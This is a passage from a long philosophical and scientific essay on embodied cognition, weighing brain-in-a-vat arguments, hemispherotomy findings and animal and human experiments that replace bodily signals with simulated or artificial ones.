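The main measure was how soon people let go of the middle key. The researchers decided in advance that an effect below 50 milliseconds would be too small to support the theory. None of the 18 laboratories found a reliable effect, and the average effect was essentially zero. The laboratories used only one version of the task, so another might produce the effect, but there was no special reason to expect this one not to.

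Körner, Castillo and colleagues (2023), in *Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels*, point out that the average may hide differences between people. In almost every laboratory, individual results formed two clusters instead of one. Perhaps understanding a sentence makes some people faster to move in the same direction and others slower, and the two effects cancel out. But differences in sentence length alone could also produce two clusters. Each person heard a given sentence with only one direction of response, so one group's matching sentences could have been slightly shorter than its mismatching ones, with the reverse true for another group. A new experiment would have to predict which people belong to which cluster.

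Even the original results would have supported only weak embodiment, because in Glenberg and Kaschak's explanation the arm's movement merely reflects what the brain has re-enacted. The failure to replicate those results is therefore not evidence about whether the arm itself contributes to thought.

### How much of thinking embodiment could explain

*The poverty of embodied cognition* (Goldinger, Papesh and colleagues, 2016) argues that embodied cognition has little to offer because its principles are either too vague to test or so obvious that nobody would deny them. Everyone agrees, for example, that hunger and tiredness affect thinking. The paper then examines whether mentioning the body helps explain nine classic findings in psychology.

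People recognise common words faster than rare ones, but in memory tests they are better at recognising which rare words they have seen before. An explanation based on bodily states would need a different state for each word, with opposite effects in the two tasks. In other experiments, people learn to sort patterns of dots into groups. Each pattern is a distorted version of an original that they never see, yet a week later they remember the original better than the patterns they studied. Memory for patterns explains this, and it is hard to see what the body could add to that explanation.

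Goldinger and colleagues accept that some skills need little calculation. A baseball fielder, for example, can catch a high ball without working out where it will land, by running so that the ball seems to rise at a constant speed. But they don't think such skills are a problem for standard theories of thinking. Of their nine topics, they find much support for embodiment only in mental rotation. Even there, the man born without arms is a reason for caution, because he judged pictures of hands in the usual way despite never having had a hand to imagine moving.

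Farina (2020), in *Embodied cognition: dimensions, domains and applications*, replies that research on embodiment has produced useful results in the study of vision, robotics and sport. Farina also says that Goldinger and colleagues define cognition too narrowly, and that they consider only mild and radical versions of the theory and leave out the most plausible views in between. Lawrence Barsalou, who developed one of the milder theories, complains in *On Staying Grounded and Avoiding Quixotic Dead Ends* that Goldinger's group repeats common misconceptions about it.

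Farina is right about the views in between. Goldinger and colleagues have a strong case against anyone who wants to replace the rest of cognitive science with a theory about bodies. Someone who claims only that the body is part of some cognitive processes doesn't have to explain why people recognise common words quickly. But this defence makes embodiment a much smaller discovery than many of its supporters hoped. Broadening the definition of cognition is no more convincing here than it was for spiders' webs.

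Goldinger and colleagues also say that people know many things that have no obvious connection with the body, such as that titanium is a metal. Large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, are a useful test of how much anyone could learn without a body. In *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, Qihui Xu and colleagues compared how people and several models rated about 4,400 words. The models came closest to people on features that don't depend much on the senses, such as how pleasant a word's meaning is. They matched people less well on sensory features, such as how strongly people experience something by touch or smell, and least well on movement features, such as how much an action involves the feet. Models that had also learned from images were closer to people on visual features. These models are now several generations old, and newer ones may do better. The results suggest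 that models learn less from text alone about movement than about things that depend little on the senses. This is some support for the idea that people get part of their concepts from their bodies, but not for the idea that the body is part of their thinking.

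## Whether a brain without a body could have a mind

Everyone in the studies of injury and paralysis still had a living body, even if they could no longer move or feel all of it. Philosophers use a thought experiment to consider what would happen without one. In it, surgeons remove a person's brain, keep it alive in a vat of nutrients, and connect its nerves to a computer that sends exactly the signals the body would have sent. If the person can't tell that anything has changed, it seems the body was never part of the mind.

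Philosophers usually tell this story to question whether anyone can know that they are not a brain in a vat. Cosmelli and Thompson instead used it to think about the biology of consciousness in *Embodiment or Envatment?* (2010). They complain that people who tell the story rarely ask what the vat would have to do.

### What would be enough for an experience

Ned Block holds a brain-bound view of experience. When someone sees a red apple, the light, the eyes and the heartbeat all help to bring the experience about. Block calls the set of things that together guarantee the experience, with nothing unnecessary included, its minimal condition, and holds that "nothing outside the brain is part of it". The heart normally keeps the brain working, but on this view, if the same brain activity somehow occurred without a heart, the person would still see red.

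Block even accepts that if stray particles happened to come together as a brain in the right state, that brain would have the same experience as one in a body, though it would not represent the same things in the world. He was replying to Alva Noë, who co-developed the sensorimotor theory and had concluded that only a creature with a body like ours could perceive as we do. Block thought Noë had mistaken a cause of experience for a constituent of it.

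Thompson and Cosmelli (2011), in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, reply that Block's claim combines two things that researchers study separately. The first is having a particular experience, which philosophers call state consciousness. Researchers study it, for example, by showing a face to one eye and a house to the other. People see the two alternately, and activity in certain areas of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, changes with what they see. The second is being conscious at all, or creature consciousness, which researchers study by comparing people who are awake with people under anaesthesia or in a coma. Creature consciousness depends heavily on the brainstem and the thalamus, which lie deeper in the brain, and Thompson and Cosmelli think it is where the body matters most.

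### Building the vat

The vat must first keep the brain alive. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of the energy the body gets from oxygen. It needs a fluid to float in, a way to get rid of waste, and a continuous supply of oxygen, glucose and salts. Blood flow must also vary with activity, because busy areas need more blood than quiet ones. In a body, blood vessels adjust the flow in response to chemicals that active brain cells release. The brain can also trigger the release of cortisol and adrenaline, which raise blood glucose.

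An engineer could not simply set the right supply from outside, because what the brain needs depends on what it is doing, and the brain starts most of its activity itself. According to one estimate that Cosmelli and Thompson cite, it uses no more than 1% of its energy budget to deal with its surroundings. The brain's activity would therefore have to control the pumps and chemical supplies, and these would in turn affect what the brain could do next, just as a brain and body affect each other.

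The vat would also have to supply signals that respond to the brain's commands. When a person moves their eyes, the image on each retina shifts, so signals recorded from an earlier scene would soon stop matching the brain's commands. The vat would have to detect each command to move the eyes and send the right signal down every fibre of the optic nerve at the right moment. Daniel Dennett argued in 1991 that even the fastest computer could not calculate all this, and that there are too many possible combinations to store the answers in advance. Thompson and Cosmelli conclude that the best and probably the only solution is to give the brain artificial sense organs and limbs that it can control.

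By this stage the vat keeps itself going and lets the brain act on its surroundings, and the vat and the brain regulate each other. Thompson and Cosmelli call it a surrogate body. It has to be organised much as a body is, though it doesn't have to be made of flesh. If they are right, a brain removed from its body needs another body to keep working normally.

They are convincing about life support, but less so about the need for real sense organs and limbs. A closed-loop simulation would also respond to the brain's commands. Dennett argued that a perfect one would be too hard to compute, but a brain may not need a perfect simulation to have a mind. People remain conscious in dark, quiet rooms, and they would probably remain conscious in a crude simulated world, even if they noticed that something was wrong with it.

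Some philosophers will say that practical difficulties don't matter, because the thought experiment only concerns what is possible in principle. Thompson and Cosmelli answer that nobody knows exactly what to imagine, since the vat might need to contain only neurons, or also the brain's supporting cells and the immune cells that interact with them. But a brain-bound theorist can include everything inside the skull, because the view concerns the brain as an organ and not just its neurons.

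### Damasio's brain and Shapiro's dilemma

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio had already described a similar case in *Descartes' Error*. He suspected that a brain would have "some mind" if its cut nerves received realistic imitations of the body's signals. But supplying them would mean building a substitute for the body, which would confirm that a normal mind needs body-like signals. He also doubted that the imitation could be good enough. When someone judges that a dog is dangerous, for example, their heart speeds up and their brain registers the change. The vat would have to imitate the right bodily changes for every such judgement.

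Lawrence Shapiro defends a version of the embodied view but finds Damasio's argument confused. If the vat can match the body's signals exactly, Shapiro argues, there is no reason for the mind to be less than normal. If it can't, Damasio has denied that the imagined case is possible, rather than described a brain that gets the usual signals but has an unusual mind.

Thompson and Cosmelli defend Damasio by pointing out that identical signals don't guarantee identical brain states. Brains are so sensitive to small differences that two nearly identical ones would soon diverge, even if they received the same signals. They would then issue different commands and so need different signals in return. Random physical noise probably makes an exact match impossible. Thompson and Cosmelli leave open whether a brain with a poorer match would still be conscious.

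This doesn't fully answer Shapiro. One bad night's sleep would also have made a person's brain develop slightly differently, but their mind would still have been normal. The signals have to suit what this brain is doing, whether or not they match what some other brain receives. If the vat supplies suitable signals, Shapiro can still ask why the mind would not be normal. Unsuitable signals may well make the mind abnormal, but a brain-bound theorist would expect that too, because the wrong signals would disturb the brain.

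### Part of the mind or life support

Even if every working vat would have to be a surrogate body, the body might still be only a necessary cause of consciousness rather than a part of it. A tank that keeps a tropical fish alive has to do much of what the sea does, such as supplying oxygen, removing waste and staying warm, and it has to do more of this when the fish is active. The fish's heartbeat depends on the tank, but the tank is not part of the heartbeat.

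Cosmelli and Thompson argue that if the brain processes crucial for consciousness can't occur without a body, we have reason to think that the body is a constituent of consciousness and not just a cause. The fish tank example shows why this isn't enough. They also point out that any change in neural activity affects blood flow and chemistry, which affect the neurons in turn, so nobody can change the brain while holding the body fixed, or the reverse. But as Baumgartner and Wilutzky argued about eye movements, being unable to separate two things is consistent with one being either a constituent of the other or only a cause.

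Cosmelli and Thompson admit that nobody has a clear way to tell causes from constituents in the biology of consciousness. They take this as a reason not to assume that the brain is enough, but it is just as good a reason not to assume that the body is one of the constituents. They also call their view the "null hypothesis", meaning that researchers should accept it until someone disproves it. By Wheeler's reasoning, however, the burden of proof is on Cosmelli and Thompson.

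The brain in a vat doesn't give much support to the view that the mind is confined to the brain either. Clark (2009), in *Spreading the Joy?*, argues that consciousness is probably all in the head but rejects the brain in a vat as a way to show it. The brain area MT is important for seeing movement, and people with damage there can see the world as a series of still scenes. Suppose scientists put a brain with a damaged MT in a vat that does MT's work, and the person sees movement again. We wouldn't conclude that MT is not normally part of the machinery for seeing movement, since the vat has taken over its job. Similarly, if a vat does all the work of a body, the brain's success in the vat doesn't show that the body's work was outside the mind. A complicated enough vat could even do the work of every neuron but one, and thinking would not all take place in the remaining neuron.

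Similarly, if a child in a vat adds on simulated fingers and the vat keeps the count, a correct answer doesn't show that the child's brain did all the adding.

### What Thompson and Cosmelli concede

Thompson and Cosmelli grant that what a person experiences may depend only on the state of their brain. Following the philosopher Susan Hurley, they note that people with the same brain states might always have the same experiences, even if nobody could be in those states without a body. Their main claim is that nobody will be able to explain consciousness by studying neurons alone, because the brain can't be disconnected from the body.

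A brain-bound theorist can accept most of that. In Clark's example, a television picture depends at every moment on the signal from the transmitter, so any explanation of why the picture changes as it does must mention the signal. But this doesn't make the transmitter part of what produces the picture. If experience depends only on brain states, the body's role in consciousness could be like the transmitter's. Even if we must mention the body to explain consciousness, Thompson and Cosmelli need another reason to conclude that it is part of the system that is conscious.

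Thompson and Cosmelli also find it hard to keep to their concession that experience depends only on brain states. Block's accidental brain would be in the same state as an ordinary one, so by that concession it would have the same experience. They deny that it would have any, comparing it to a stomach outside a body, which would not be digesting even if it went through all the usual internal states. They could avoid the contradiction by limiting the concession to creatures that already have a body or a surrogate, but then they would not be conceding what Block claims.

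The comparison with a stomach is also circular. Digestion breaks down food for a body, so it involves more than the stomach. Thompson and Cosmelli think experience is similar because they accept the enactive view, on which consciousness is part of how a living body regulates itself. Someone who rejects that view has no reason to accept the comparison.

The philosopher Jesse Prinz objects that nobody has found cells outside the brain whose activity follows the content and timing of experience. Damage to the relevant brain areas also takes away experiences of the body, while phantom pain can continue after the limb is gone. Thompson and Cosmelli reply that all of this evidence comes from people who were already conscious, so it helps explain why someone feels pain in a hand instead of a foot, but not why they are conscious at all. This criticism is fair, but their own evidence about why people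 are conscious at all concerns the brainstem and other deep structures that regulate the body, which are also inside the skull.

### Whether the body is too slow

Clark has a more promising argument for confining consciousness to the brain, based on an idea from the philosopher and neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith. The body acts as a low-pass filter, which lets slow signals through and blocks fast ones, much as a wall lets through the bass of a neighbour's music but blocks most of the treble. The body does this because it has mass and can't move very fast. Nobody can wave a hand a hundred times a second, so rapid patterns in the brain's activity are lost before they can affect the world and return through the senses.

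Inside the brain, by contrast, groups of neurons that are quite far apart can fire within a thousandth of a second of each other. According to some theories, the brain uses this precise timing to combine information into a single experience, or to pass information from perception into working memory. If one of these theories is right, Clark argues, the body can influence the processes that produce conscious experience but is too slow to take part in them.

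This lets Clark accept an example that Noë uses to support the opposite view. Perhaps the only way to get the exact flavour of a wine is to roll it around the tongue. Clark can agree that the brain would never go through the right states without the tongue and the wine. He can still say that they only drive the brain through those states, and that the fast processes that produce the experience are in the brain.

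The argument covers conscious experience but not all thinking. Clark still believes that gestures can be part of reasoning, since reasoning can be slow, and the same would apply to counting on fingers. Clark also limits the conclusion to people as they were in 2009 and allows that a fast enough connection between brain and machine might extend consciousness. *The Parity Argument for Extended Consciousness* uses the prospect of such technology to argue that Clark and Chalmers have no good reason to hold that the mind extends beyond the head while consciousness stays inside it. This argument is a reason to doubt that the skull matters in itself, but Clark already agrees that it doesn't.

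Thompson and Cosmelli raise the more basic problem that the body is sometimes faster than the brain, since light passes through the eye in much less time than the brain takes to respond to it. But Clark only needs movement to be slow, because the embodied theories in question say that perception involves moving and sensing the results.

They also reply that fast processes may be only one necessary part of perceiving. A violin string may vibrate hundreds of times a second while the bow moves across it once, but the bow is still part of playing the violin. Clark could answer that the bow only makes the string vibrate, and that experience is more like the vibration than the playing. The two sides disagree about exactly that, so a difference in speed can't settle the dispute.

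Thompson and Cosmelli's best reply is that being awake is not a fast process. A person's experiences change from moment to moment, but the person may stay conscious all day. If being conscious at all depends on slow regulation of the body, then the body is not too slow to take part. The brainstem also affects the rest of the brain partly through slow-acting chemicals, so if slowness ruled out a role in consciousness, it would rule out some of the brain's own activity too.

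### Brain tissue that surgeons have disconnected

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting all the connections between a diseased hemisphere and the rest of the brain, an operation called hemispherotomy. They leave the hemisphere in the skull with its blood supply, but it can no longer send commands to the body or receive signals from it, except that in some patients a pathway for smell remains. The other hemisphere stays connected to the body, and the patient is awake and can talk about their experiences. Some researchers have wondered whether the isolated hemisphere could have experiences of its own, which would make it an "island of awareness".

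Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, studied ten children who had this kind of surgery. Surgeons disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven children and a large region at the back and side of one hemisphere in the other three. The researchers compared recordings from 19 scalp electrodes, made while the children were awake, from the year before surgery and from 7 to 35 months after it. They left out stretches that showed epileptic activity.

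They measured the strength of very slow waves, from one every two seconds to two a second, and how quickly the signal's strength falls as the frequency rises. If the strength is proportional to 1/f², doubling the frequency f leaves a quarter of it, and if it is proportional to 1/f³, doubling f leaves an eighth. A steeper fall means that slow activity is more dominant, which is typical of deep sleep, general anaesthesia and the vegetative state.

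| | Isolated cortex | Same area on the connected side |
|---|---|---|
| Very slow waves became stronger after surgery | 10 of 10 children | 9 of 10, but no reliable average change |
| Strength fell more steeply with frequency after surgery | 10 of 10 children | 5 of 10, and no reliable average change |
| Closest match among 44 healthy children | Between the middle and deepest stages of non-REM sleep | Awake |

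The isolated cortex's activity differed from healthy sleep, however. Its slow waves were weaker and longer, and it had no spindles, the short bursts of faster waves that the thalamus helps produce during sleep. Colombo and colleagues conclude that it probably had little or no awareness, but they advise caution. Depending on the study, 12% to 45% of people woken from non-REM sleep report a dream. People with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, can be awake and conscious while their brains produce strong slow waves. Scalp electrodes can also miss small areas that are active in a different way. And an isolated hemisphere cannot report any experience it might have or show it through behavior.

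Brain scans have given less consistent results. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues, 2020), a very small study, found that activity in the isolated hemisphere resembled that of patients with only minimal signs of consciousness. *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* (Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues, 2026) reports scans of 26 people after the operation, only eight of whom had an isolated hemisphere with little enough damage to analyse. In these eight, areas of the default-mode network, which is more active when people daydream or remember, still became more and less active together, much as in healthy people. But some other areas normally become less active when the network becomes more active, and this pattern was weaker.

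Bauer and colleagues regard the network's activity as necessary for consciousness but not enough to prove it. Even the claim that it is necessary is doubtful, because the network can break down during vivid psychedelic experiences, as Colombo and colleagues point out. The network can also persist in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, so the scans and the electrical recordings don't contradict each other. Bauer's team also could not rule out that some of the signal near the middle of the brain came from the healthy side.

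Even if better tests showed that the isolated hemispheres are unconscious, this would not count against the brain-bound view, because those hemispheres have lost contact with the brainstem and thalamus as well as with the body. Colombo's team thinks that losing contact with the brainstem and thalamus is the main cause of the slow waves, since the healthy hemisphere had also lost its connections to the opposite hemisphere but its activity did not slow noticeably.

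If an isolated hemisphere turned out to be conscious, that would seriously challenge the view that experience requires a continuing exchange of signals between brain, body and world. It would be less of a problem for Thompson and Cosmelli's claim about life support, because the hemisphere still gets its blood from a living body. The hemisphere was also connected to that body for years before the operation, so its consciousness wouldn't show that a brain that had never had a body could become conscious.

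Both teams suggest stimulating the isolated cortex and measuring how complex its electrical response is. Colombo and colleagues say that this method, with magnetic pulses as the stimulus, can detect consciousness even in people whose brains produce strong slow waves.

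## Experiments that have replaced bodily signals with artificial ones

An isolated hemisphere gets almost no signals from the body. In other experiments, researchers have replaced some of the usual signals with artificial ones. It matters a lot whether the artificial signals respond to what the brain does.

Suppose someone's arm is numb and paralysed, and a device sends their brain signals like those from a healthy arm. If the device uses playback, it sends signals that somebody fixed or recorded beforehand, so the person may try to bend their elbow and still get the signals of a straight arm. If it uses closed-loop simulation, it repeats four steps many times a second:

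1. Record the brain's commands to the arm.
2. Calculate how a real arm would have moved.
3. Work out which signals that movement would have sent back.
4. Deliver those signals to the brain before they are out of date.

Playback leaves out the first three steps. Brain-bound theorists expect this to cause problems because the brain predicts the signals its commands will produce, and playback makes those predictions wrong. Embodied theorists also expect problems, because a recording can't do what an arm does. So if people or animals do better with closed-loop simulation than with playback, the result doesn't favour either view.

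The two sides disagree about a perfect simulation of a body part, as they did about a device that does a finger's job. Brain-bound theorists think neither the body part nor its simulation is part of the thinking. Embodied theorists can claim either that whatever plays the body part's role is part of the mind (the functional claim) or that the biological part itself matters and no simulation can fully replace it (the material claim).

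Experiments so far have replaced what an animal sees, what happens when it tries to move, or a few of the signals from a hand. All of them left most of the body in place, and no one has yet simulated every signal from a limb.

### Seeing without control

In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised ten pairs of kittens in the dark and let them see only inside a lit carousel. One kitten in each pair walked around, and its movements pulled the other along in a basket, so both saw much the same things. The kittens spent three hours a day in the carousel, according to *Rediscovering Richard Held*. Held and Hein then put them on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a patterned surface just below one half and far below the other. The active kittens avoided the apparent drop, but the passive kittens showed no sign of telling the two sides apart. They also didn't stretch out their paws when they approached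 a surface, or blink when something came towards them.

The carousel worked like playback for the passive kittens, because another animal's movements determined what they saw. Enactivists often cite the experiment as evidence that seeing depends on acting. But *Where Is the Action in Perception?* describes another possibility, that both kittens had the same visual experiences and the passive one had not learned to connect them with its own movements. A brain-bound theorist could accept that explanation. The passive kittens may also have been bored. In 1988, Richard Walk and colleagues repeated the experiment with extra groups of passive kittens, including some that could control when their cart moved, and concluded that attention can substitute for self-produced movement in learning to see depth.

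Attinger (2018), in *Visuomotor Coupling Shapes a Sensorimotor Circuit in Mouse Cortex*, looked inside the brains of mice to see what they had failed to learn, which nobody could do with the kittens. The work, done with Bo Wang and Georg Keller, first appeared in 2017. The mice lived in the dark except for six two-hour sessions, in which they ran on a ball with their heads held still, surrounded by a screen that showed a virtual corridor. They trained in pairs. When the "coupled" mouse ran, the corridor moved past both mice at that mouse's running speed. The "uncoupled" mouse could also run, but its running did not affect what it saw.

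The researchers then gave both groups control of the corridor and recorded neurons in the primary visual cortex, where the brain first processes images. Now and then, they stopped the corridor for a second while the mouse was still running. In the nine coupled mice, 38% of 2,259 neurons became more active during these stops, compared with 20% of 2,104 neurons in the nine uncoupled mice.

To find out what the neurons were responding to, the researchers replayed the same scenes, including the stops, and looked at moments when the mouse was standing still. The coupled mice's neurons, taken together, no longer responded to the stops, so they had been responding to the mismatch between running and seeing. The uncoupled mice's neurons responded about as much as before, so they had mostly been responding to the sight of the corridor stopping.

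Attinger explains the mismatch response as a subtraction. Running excites certain neurons according to how fast the scene should be moving, while the moving scene inhibits them by way of another type of neuron:

activity ≈ expected movement of the scene − actual movement of the scene

While a mouse runs normally, the excitation from running and the inhibition from the moving scene are about equal, and the neurons stay fairly quiet. If the scene stops, the inhibition falls and the neurons fire. Attinger and colleagues tested this by using light to switch on the inhibiting neurons during a mismatch, and the response disappeared. Running and moving scenes each affected the visual cortex about as much in the uncoupled mice as in the coupled mice, but the uncoupled mice didn't combine the two signals in the normal way. Once all the mice lived in normal light and could control what they saw, the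 difference between the groups disappeared within about eight days. In *NMDA receptors in visual cortex are necessary for normal visuomotor integration*, Widmer, O'Toole and Keller traced some of this learning to receptors in the visual cortex itself that help change the connections between neurons.

This result fits the brain-bound view, because the missing ability was a pattern of connections in the brain. A defender of the sensorimotor theory can say that the coupled mice had learned how sights change with movement, as the theory requires. But both groups received real signals from their legs as they ran. The experiment shows that a mouse has to control what it sees to learn to predict it, which could be true whether or not its legs are part of its seeing.

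### A virtual room

Rats can find their way around a virtual room, but their brains respond to it differently than to a real one. In *Multisensory Control of Hippocampal Spatiotemporal Selectivity* (2013), Ravassard, Kees and colleagues recorded from place cells in six rats. Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular place. The rats ran along a 2.2-metre track in a room with a different picture on each wall, or along a virtual copy of the track. In the virtual room, a device held the rat's body in place while its legs ran, so it saw the walls move and felt its legs working, but its inner ears detected no travel. It also could not use smells or textures to tell one part of the track from another.

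| | Real track | Virtual track |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons active on the track | 45.5% | 20.4% |
| Active neurons whose firing depended on the rat's location | 99% | 96% |
| Average width of the area where a cell fired | 44.3 cm | 55.8 cm |
| Cells active in both running directions | Fired at the same position | Fired at the same distance from the start |

The last row shows the strangest difference. On the real track, a cell might fire 60 centimetres from the west wall whichever way the rat was running, but on the virtual track the same cell might fire once the rat had run 60 centimetres from either end. A brain rhythm that normally speeds up as a rat runs faster also stopped doing so on the virtual track.

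Ravassard and colleagues think that sight and the feeling of running are enough to give a rat a mental map, but that it needs other signals to activate all of its place cells. *Naturalistic neuroscience and virtual reality*, a 2022 review, puts more emphasis on conflict between the senses, since the rat's eyes signaled movement while its inner ears signaled that it was still.

Later experiments support the idea that the inner ear matters. Aghajan, Acharya and colleagues (2014), in *Impaired spatial selectivity and intact phase precession in two-dimensional virtual reality*, again held rats' bodies in place but let them explore an open virtual space, and found that their place cells responded less selectively to location. Aronov and Tank built a system in which rats could turn their whole bodies and walk in any direction. Place cells and other neurons that track position and direction then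 behaved much as they do in the real world. Still, some differences remain even when animals can turn. *Spatial cell firing during virtual navigation of open arenas by head-restrained mice* reports on mice that could turn on the spot. Of 231 hippocampal neurons, 179 acted as place cells in a real arena and 185 in a virtual one, but the area in which each cell fired was 1.44 times as large in the virtual arena.

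An embodied theorist might say that Aronov and Tank restored part of the rats' navigation by letting them turn. But turning also restored the signals from the inner ear, and a brain-bound theorist will say that only these signals mattered. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to keep a rat still and stimulate the nerves from its inner ears as if it were turning. If its place cells then worked normally, turning itself would not be necessary. This result would still be consistent with the functional claim, because the stimulator would have taken over the inner ear's role.

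### Swimming without muscles

The rats moved their own legs, but the six- and seven-day-old zebrafish in *Brain-wide neuronal dynamics during motor adaptation in zebrafish* (Ahrens, Li and colleagues, 2012) were paralysed with a toxin that stops nerves from activating muscles. A zebrafish in a stream swims forwards in short bursts to avoid drifting backwards, and it judges its drift partly by watching the scene below. The paralysed fish still sent swimming commands down their motor nerves. Electrodes recorded the commands, and a computer used them to move a striped pattern under the fish, as if the fish were swimming against a current.

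The computer updated the fish's virtual speed 60 times a second with this formula:

v = −1 + g × m

Here v is the speed in centimetres per second, and −1 is the current carrying the fish backwards. The strength of the swimming command is m, and g is the gain, which sets how fast a command of a given strength moves the fish. If m is 1 and g is 3, the fish moves forwards at 2 centimetres per second. If the researchers reduce g to 1, the same command only keeps the fish where it is, and it has to swim three times as hard to get back to its old speed. Changing g in effect makes the fish stronger or weaker.

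The fish adapted to changes in gain. Their first burst after a change was the same as before, but from the second burst on, they swam harder when the gain was low and more gently when it was high. The adjustment was complete after about ten bursts, or 7 to 10 seconds. To test whether the fish had learned, the researchers next showed them a pattern that moved steadily for ten seconds whatever they did, and then gave them control again at a medium gain. The first burst was still stronger in fish that had previously had low gain. So the fish had remembered how hard they needed to swim, although none of their muscles had moved.

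The researchers also replayed to each fish three minutes of the pattern that its own commands had produced, and most of the fish began to swim erratically. The fish saw the same pattern as before, and the only difference was that they no longer controlled it.

In six fish, Ahrens and colleagues used a laser to destroy about 60 spots in the inferior olive, a structure in the brainstem. These fish still swam against the current but no longer reliably learned to adjust to the gain, while five fish with similar damage elsewhere still adjusted. With so few fish, a small remaining adjustment would have been hard to detect. In a later experiment, Ahrens, Huang and colleagues also decoded turns from the nerve signals, which let paralysed fish steer through a two-dimensional scene and avoid its dark parts (*Two-photon calcium imaging during fictive navigation in virtual environments*, 2013).

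These results count against a material claim about muscles, at least for this kind of learning, because the fish learned how hard to swim while their muscles did nothing. Someone who makes the functional claim can say that the computer took over the tail's role, while a brain-bound theorist can say that the fish's brain did all the learning and the computer only supplied it with information.

The computer simulated how swimming looks to the fish, but not how it feels. The fish received none of the usual signals from a moving tail or from their balance organs, and Ahrens and colleagues saw no obvious harm to their behaviour. Some of the signals a body sends may therefore be unnecessary for a given task, even when the animal normally gets them. Learning how hard to swim is also a very different task from adding five to seven.

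### Artificial touch

To simulate a hand, researchers have to supply touch as well as sight. O'Doherty, Lebedev and colleagues (2011), in *Active tactile exploration using a brain-machine-brain interface*, implanted electrodes in the movement and touch areas of two monkeys' brains. The monkeys saw up to three identical-looking objects on a screen and could explore them with a cursor or a virtual arm. When it touched an object, the electrodes stimulated the touch area in a pattern that represented the object's texture. One texture consisted of 200 pulses a second in ten groups, another of 400 pulses a second in five groups, and the third of no pulses. The monkeys got fruit juice if they stayed on the object with the first texture.

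Recording and stimulating at the same time was difficult because each pulse masked the brain's own activity for 5 to 10 milliseconds. The device therefore alternated between 50 milliseconds of recording and 50 milliseconds of stimulation.

When the monkeys moved the cursor or arm with a joystick, both chose the right object about 91% of the time. The researchers then disconnected the joystick and used the monkeys' brain activity instead. One monkey's accuracy fell to 74% and the other's to 50%, both well above the 33% expected from guessing. The second monkey may have done worse because the researchers recorded only 50 of its neurons, compared with more than 200 in the first. In an easier version of the task, the researchers left out the stimulation on some trials. The monkeys did no better than chance on those trials, so they had been relying on the artificial touch.

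One monkey received the pulses in the brain area for its hand. The other received them in the area for its leg and still learned to use them to explore with a virtual arm. This suggests that an artificial signal can be useful without accurately copying the one it replaces, as long as it depends reliably on what the animal does.

O'Doherty and colleagues also replayed movements of the virtual arm while the monkeys just watched. The researchers could reconstruct the arm's path from activity in the monkeys' movement area about as accurately as when the monkeys were moving it by hand. This complicates closed-loop simulation, because activity that looks like a command may partly reflect what the animal is seeing.

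The researchers proposed that such devices could "liberate a brain from the physical constraints of the body". Their device did this for only one of each monkey's arms, in one task. The monkeys still watched the screen with their own eyes and swallowed the juice they earned. In the trials with accuracies of 74% and 50%, they also still held the disconnected joystick, so their real hands could have kept sending signals. When the researchers took the joystick away, they also made the task easier. One monkey then improved from about one reward a minute to three, while the other stayed at about two.

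People can use artificial touch in a similar way. *A brain-computer interface that evokes tactile sensations improves robotic arm control* (Flesher et al., 2021) describes a man with paralysed arms and legs who controlled a robotic arm through electrodes in his brain's movement area. He could always see the arm, and in some trials sensors in the robotic hand also triggered stimulation of his brain's touch area. Adding touch cut his median time on a standard arm test of picking up and moving objects from 20.9 to 10.2 seconds per trial, mainly because he spent less time trying to get hold of the object. His average score also rose from 17 to 21, according to *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation*, a review of such devices.

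Only one person took part, so it is unknown how typical this improvement is. A brain-bound theorist would say his brain did better because it had better information. On the functional claim, the robotic hand had begun to do more of what a hand does. Both explanations predict that he would be faster with touch. The material claim is harder to apply, because handling objects with a robot might involve no thinking outside the brain, even if counting on one's own fingers does.

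Artificial touch is still crude. A person's palm and fingers have about 17,000 nerve fibres for touch, while an implant stimulates the brain through a few dozen electrodes. People often describe the result as tingling or buzzing. *Biomimetic stimulation patterns drive natural artificial touch percepts using intracortical microstimulation* (Hobbs, Greenspon and colleagues, 2025) reports that the sensation felt more natural when stimulation imitated the nervous system's response to real touch, which includes strong bursts of activity when contact begins and ends. Giacomo Valle and colleagues (2025) stimulated the brain through several electrodes in patterns, and people with spinal injuries felt edges and movement across the skin of a hand they could not otherwise feel properly.

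Researchers still have far to go in reproducing touch. In another experiment from that year, Ceci Verbaarschot and colleagues let three people adjust the stimulation until it felt like touching a particular object, such as a cat, a key or a towel. When the participants later felt these sensations without being told which was which, they matched them to the right object 35% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Researchers have made even less progress in simulating the sense of joint position, which a child would need to count on their fingers with their eyes closed.

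### What remains after an amputation

A simulated hand also needs somewhere in the brain to send its signals. In the study that found the same brain activity for a phantom hand as for the real one, *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025) scanned three adults before they lost an arm and for up to five years afterwards. The brain's maps of the hand and of the lips, whose area is close to the hand's, stayed much the same. Many neuroscientists used to think that when someone loses a hand, neighbouring parts of the brain's body map soon take over the hand's area.

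This is encouraging for engineers because it suggests that a device could use the brain's existing map of the hand years after an amputation. A lasting map would also make it easier to compare someone's thinking before and after a simulation replaced their hand, because the brain might not have changed much in between. But three people is a very small sample, and *Pandora's Box*, a short commentary, points out that it would help to know whether the map also lasts in people who have accepted that the limb is gone.

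The result is weak evidence about whether the hand was ever part of anyone's thinking. A brain-bound theorist can say that the brain keeps what it needs without the hand. An embodied theorist can reply that the brain has kept only a map of the hand, and that the hand itself may once have done part of the brain's work.

### Making the heart race

Researchers have also interfered with the signals from an internal organ. Hsueh and colleagues (2023), in *Cardiogenic control of affective behavioural state*, bred or treated mice so that their heart muscle responded to light. They then used flashes of light to raise the heart rate from about 660 to about 900 beats a minute while the mice were free to move around. This was a kind of playback, because the flashes imposed an artificial rhythm on the real heart regardless of what the mouse's brain was doing.

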